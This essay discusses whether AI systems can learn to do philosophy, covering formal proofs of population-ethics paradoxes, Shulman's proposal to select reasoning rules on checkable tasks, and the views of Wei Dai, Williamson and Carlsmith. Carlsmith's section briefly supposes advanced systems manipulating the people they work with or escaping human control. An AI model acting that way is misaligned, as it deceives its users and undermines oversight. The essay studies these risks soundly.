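B seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than B, because it has the same number of people, more total welfare and perfect equality. If "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. But everyone in Z has a life barely worth living, and most people find it hard to believe that Z is better than the million excellent lives in A. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

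A programmer could state in Lean the two comparison principles, along with transitivity and the claim that Z is not better than A, and confirm that they contradict each other. The proof would not show which to give up. The philosopher Michael Huemer accepts that Z is better, while Larry Temkin questions transitivity. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved stronger results from weaker principles, so rejecting the principles used here does not end the problem.

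Formalisation also exposes assumptions that an informal summary leaves out. The economist John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from axioms of rational choice and the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. People easily forget that the axioms must hold for society's ranking of outcomes as well as for each individual's preferences. A proof checker would reject the proof without that assumption.

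Finding a theorem worth proving is the hard part. In a quick informal test, a contributor to an online forum asked Claude for three new impossibility proofs in ethics. The first showed that uncertainty about which moral theory is right does not get around Arrhenius's result, which the contributor found fairly obvious. A commenter noticed that this proof introduced an axiom it never used. The second result followed from one of the proof's own definitions. The third was a trivial special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970.

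Models that find major mathematical proofs can presumably do better now, but rewarding them only for valid proofs would still mostly produce trivial ones. A program can catch some of these by flagging unused axioms. It can also look for a case in which only one axiom is false, which would prove that axiom is needed. Philosophers still have to judge whether the axioms are plausible and the result is interesting.

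### Carl Shulman's proposal

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed using checkable questions to choose a method for answering uncheckable ones. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train many superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", meaning broad rules for forming beliefs. The systems might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions about particular cases relative to general principles, in how much they value simplicity over fitting the data, or in how they extend lessons from observation to questions that observation cannot settle. Developers would then see which systems do best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and ask those systems the unverifiable questions.

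No one grades any philosophy in this approach, unlike in the escalating ladder, where each generation of models grades the next. But the approach assumes that the rules that work best on checkable questions also work best on other questions.

Skill on checkable problems may not carry over to philosophy. People untrained in physics expect heavy stones to fall much faster than light ones, so a system that trusts intuitions may do badly in physics. Selecting for skill in physics would therefore favour systems that discount intuitions. Such a system might set aside the nearly universal reaction that it is wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient to save five, even though the unreliability of intuitions about falling stones is little evidence about the reliability of moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog grants that answers in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, which good reasoning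 cannot supply.

Some rules also make no difference to any checkable question. Two systems could make identical forecasts but disagree about how much weight moral intuitions deserve, and the selection process could not distinguish between them. If five systems win, and each is equally likely to trust or distrust moral intuitions, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five will agree, which would look like a discovery even though it happened by chance. Taking a mixture of the winners' views, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests, would not correct this either.

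Bentham's Bulldog replies that the proposal gives about as much assurance as we can get that the answers are right. A commenter at Forethought objected that if the two kinds of question differ, careful reasoning can adjust for that. The author agreed to add a test on unverifiable questions where people are confident of the answer. The commenter thought this better but still too narrow, because we can also ask whether a system's basic rules are plausible in themselves. That seems right, but it relies on the philosophical judgement that the proposal was meant to avoid.

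Researchers could partly test the assumption with today's models. They could give copies of a model different rules of reasoning, rank the copies on physics and mathematics, and see whether the ranking holds for law or economic forecasting. If the ranking changed completely from one checkable subject to another, there would be little reason to trust it in ethics.

Researchers could also use philosophical questions that have been settled. Kant thought that space had to obey Euclid's geometry, and twentieth-century physics showed that it does not. Researchers could train systems on texts from before 1900 and see which rules lead them away from Kant's view. However, settled questions are those that observation or proof could eventually resolve, so they may differ from the questions that remain open.

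Even a successful method would need public trust. Shulman said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that even once AI systems can give honest advice, society may need a lot of work to be able to trust and test it.

### Wei Dai on the method of philosophy

Dai thinks it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to work equally well for science and philosophy. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) quotes his argument from 2023 that we understand the method of science much better than that of philosophy, and that the two do not look alike on the surface.

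For science, Dai points to Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for learning from observations. The rule gives every computer program that could have produced the data so far a weight of 2^−*n*, where *n* is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much, which makes the preference for simple theories exact. For mathematics, he points to formal logic and set theory. Dai admits that these accounts are imperfect but knows of nothing even remotely like them for philosophy.

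In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. He divides it into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and learning from this to change how one proposes and evaluates in future. He thinks a model might learn to evaluate from examples, but there is little data on how philosophers propose ideas, and how they change their approach can't be observed directly. A developer who trained only an evaluator and then searched for the arguments it rated highest would leave out the other two activities, and Dai sees no way to be confident that this would end well.

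Five years later, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compared philosophy to hands, which image generators of the time often drew with six fingers. In both cases, good examples were scarce and bad ones plentiful. Dai expected the problem with hands to be solved, because anyone can recognise a bad hand and photograph more good ones, but he saw no similar remedy for philosophy.

It is less clear that we have to understand a method before a model can learn it. Nobody has a formal account of how mathematicians come up with their ideas, and no scientist uses Solomonoff induction, because it cannot be computed. Levent Alpöge still found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and several proof checkers accepted it. Mathematics has a reliable way to recognise success, so training can reward whatever works. Dai's argument is therefore stronger about recognising good philosophy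 than about explaining how philosophers produce it.

If he is right, AI systems' philosophical ability could lag behind their other abilities. In a reply to Carlsmith, he returned to the concern he had raised with Leike and added that by the time such a lag appeared, it might be too late to stop AI development. He later saw a narrow way out, in which the systems realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why that is dangerous. He expects them to lack this insight by default, though it may be easier to train than philosophical skill. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, he was still discussing whether such a lag is inevitable.

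### Evolution and Williamson

Bentham's Bulldog offers evolution as a precedent for transfer. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for solving puzzles like Newcomb's problem, but the intelligence it produced also lets people do philosophy. Training on checkable problems might have the same side effect, and developers, unlike evolution, can aim at philosophical ability directly.

How much this shows depends on how good human philosophy is. In *It seems like human philosophy is more effective than it has any right to be*, Dai himself once argued that it is surprisingly effective. A critic replied that the successes he cited came from mathematics and economics, and that he had just called them philosophy. People can prove or test a good deal in those fields. Without those examples, the claim that evolution gave us philosophical ability rests mostly on our own opinion of our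 philosophy.

Evidence from individual people is also inconclusive. In an online discussion, a commenter pointed out that Dai is good at both philosophy and technical work, and guessed that both depend on intelligence and careful thinking. Dai replied that many people are far better than he is at technical work but show little talent for philosophy or interest in it. Both observations are consistent with a moderate correlation between the two skills, in which case models' philosophical ability would probably lag behind their technical ability but could still improve.

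Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, rejects the idea that philosophy is a special case. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he regards it as a science that, like mathematics, does without experiments. He thinks its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from one another, and that theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. He also thinks philosophy advances through small contributions by thousands of people rather than a few visionary leaps. If he is right, systems that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, and many copies could work on its problems in parallel. The post considers Dai more likely to be right, but without much confidence.

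An example from the discussion of Bentham's Bulldog's post supports Williamson. We believe that stars continue to exist after they leave the observable universe, although nobody can check. One reader pointed out that this belief comes from physics. A well-tested theory explains why we lose sight of distant stars, and it gives us no reason to think they vanish. Ordinary scientific reasoning can therefore reach conclusions that no observation will confirm. The reader thought the same was true of ethics, but ethics has no comparable theory that has passed independent tests.

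Williamson could be right about method and Dai could be right about the lag, because two subjects may use the same kinds of reasoning even though researchers can find out when they have gone wrong in only one of them. Theoretical physicists can work for decades without an experiment, and a model trained on their papers would have many of the same problems as one trained on philosophy.

### Being able to do philosophy and being disposed to do it

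Even if philosophical skill carries over, a model may not use it. Carlsmith divides the problem into capability, which is being good at the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection, and disposition, which is doing that kind and no other. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability eventually, since a system better than people at everything would also be better at this kind of philosophy. Developers may still want to speed up the capability's development, because they need trustworthy philosophical work from earlier systems.

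He worries more about disposition. A superintelligent system would know how people would extend their concepts to a new case, but it might extend them differently itself. His main example is manipulation. Suppose a system asks someone whether a certain way of influencing people is acceptable, and the person will say yes or no depending on how the system describes it. The system cannot settle what counts as manipulation by asking, because it first has to decide which way of asking is fair.

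He gives two reasons why the right disposition may be especially hard to train in philosophy. First, philosophy may not have one natural method that a model could pick up while learning other things. Different species might all arrive at the same way of assessing whether a new technology is safe, but they might not arrive at human ways of thinking about ethics. Second, feedback is scarcer. Nobody can check a ten-year forecast today, but developers can train on shorter or older forecasts whose results are known. Ethics has no such results, and even a later consensus among philosophers could be wrong.

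Researchers could help separate the two problems by asking a model to rate critiques in LMCA, then asking it in a fresh conversation to predict how careful experts rated them. If its predictions were much closer to the experts' ratings than its own ratings were, it would have knowledge of good philosophy that it does not use by default. More training on mathematics would be unlikely to fix that.

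Carlsmith thinks people can build safe AI without first answering every philosophical question. Killing people and escaping human control are easy to classify as wrong, and a system that is unsure about something subtler can often ask. He suggests first building systems that avoid the obvious dangers, then using them to work on the harder philosophy. Questions about manipulation may need answers sooner, because even the systems that help with this work could be in a position to manipulate the people they work with.

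### What training should aim at

Carlsmith says "human-like" philosophy rather than "correct" philosophy because he doubts there is always a single correct method. For example, people deciding whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments might extend their existing moral views in several ways, none objectively right, and still care a great deal about which one they follow. He thinks something similar may hold outside ethics, for instance when new science makes it unclear whether an old concept still applies.

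Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so training should aim at truth, with human judgements as evidence of it. On this view, nearly everyone could be wrong about the pigs, and a system that disagreed with us might be right. Shulman's proposal makes most sense if realism is true, because good general methods might then lead to moral truths as they lead to physical ones. Agreement between systems that started from very different assumptions would be encouraging.

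Anti-realists deny that there are independent moral truths. On one common version of this view, what is right depends on what people would value after careful reflection. Training then has to aim at the results of that reflection, and a system that departs from them has made an error, even if its theory is elegant. Skill at mathematics is not enough to identify those results, because mathematics doesn't determine, for example, how much people would come to care about pigs. Agreement among systems unlike us would also be weak evidence of what people would value. Examples of human moral thinking become more important, because they help define success.

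Bentham's Bulldog argues that this would make the task easier, because what people would care about under certain conditions is a question of fact. Developers can check some such facts. For example, members of the LMCA group rated the same critiques before and after long discussions. Developers could train a model to predict the later ratings from the earlier ones and the texts, using the later ratings as a checkable proxy for what people endorse on reflection. But a few hours of discussion are far from ideal reflection, and people disagree about what ideal reflection would involve. Different rules for the discussion might lead the same people to different views.

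A developer who is unsure whether moral realism is true can still train a system for valid inference, accurate facts and fair statements of opposing arguments, which realists and anti-realists both want. The disagreement over realism matters when the system reaches a moral conclusion that people continue to reject after hearing its best arguments. A realist has some reason to defer to the system, while an anti-realist may have none. The system could offer its own opinion about realism, but nobody could check that answer either. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post predicted that a superintelligence would declare moral realism false and that realist philosophers would refuse to believe it.
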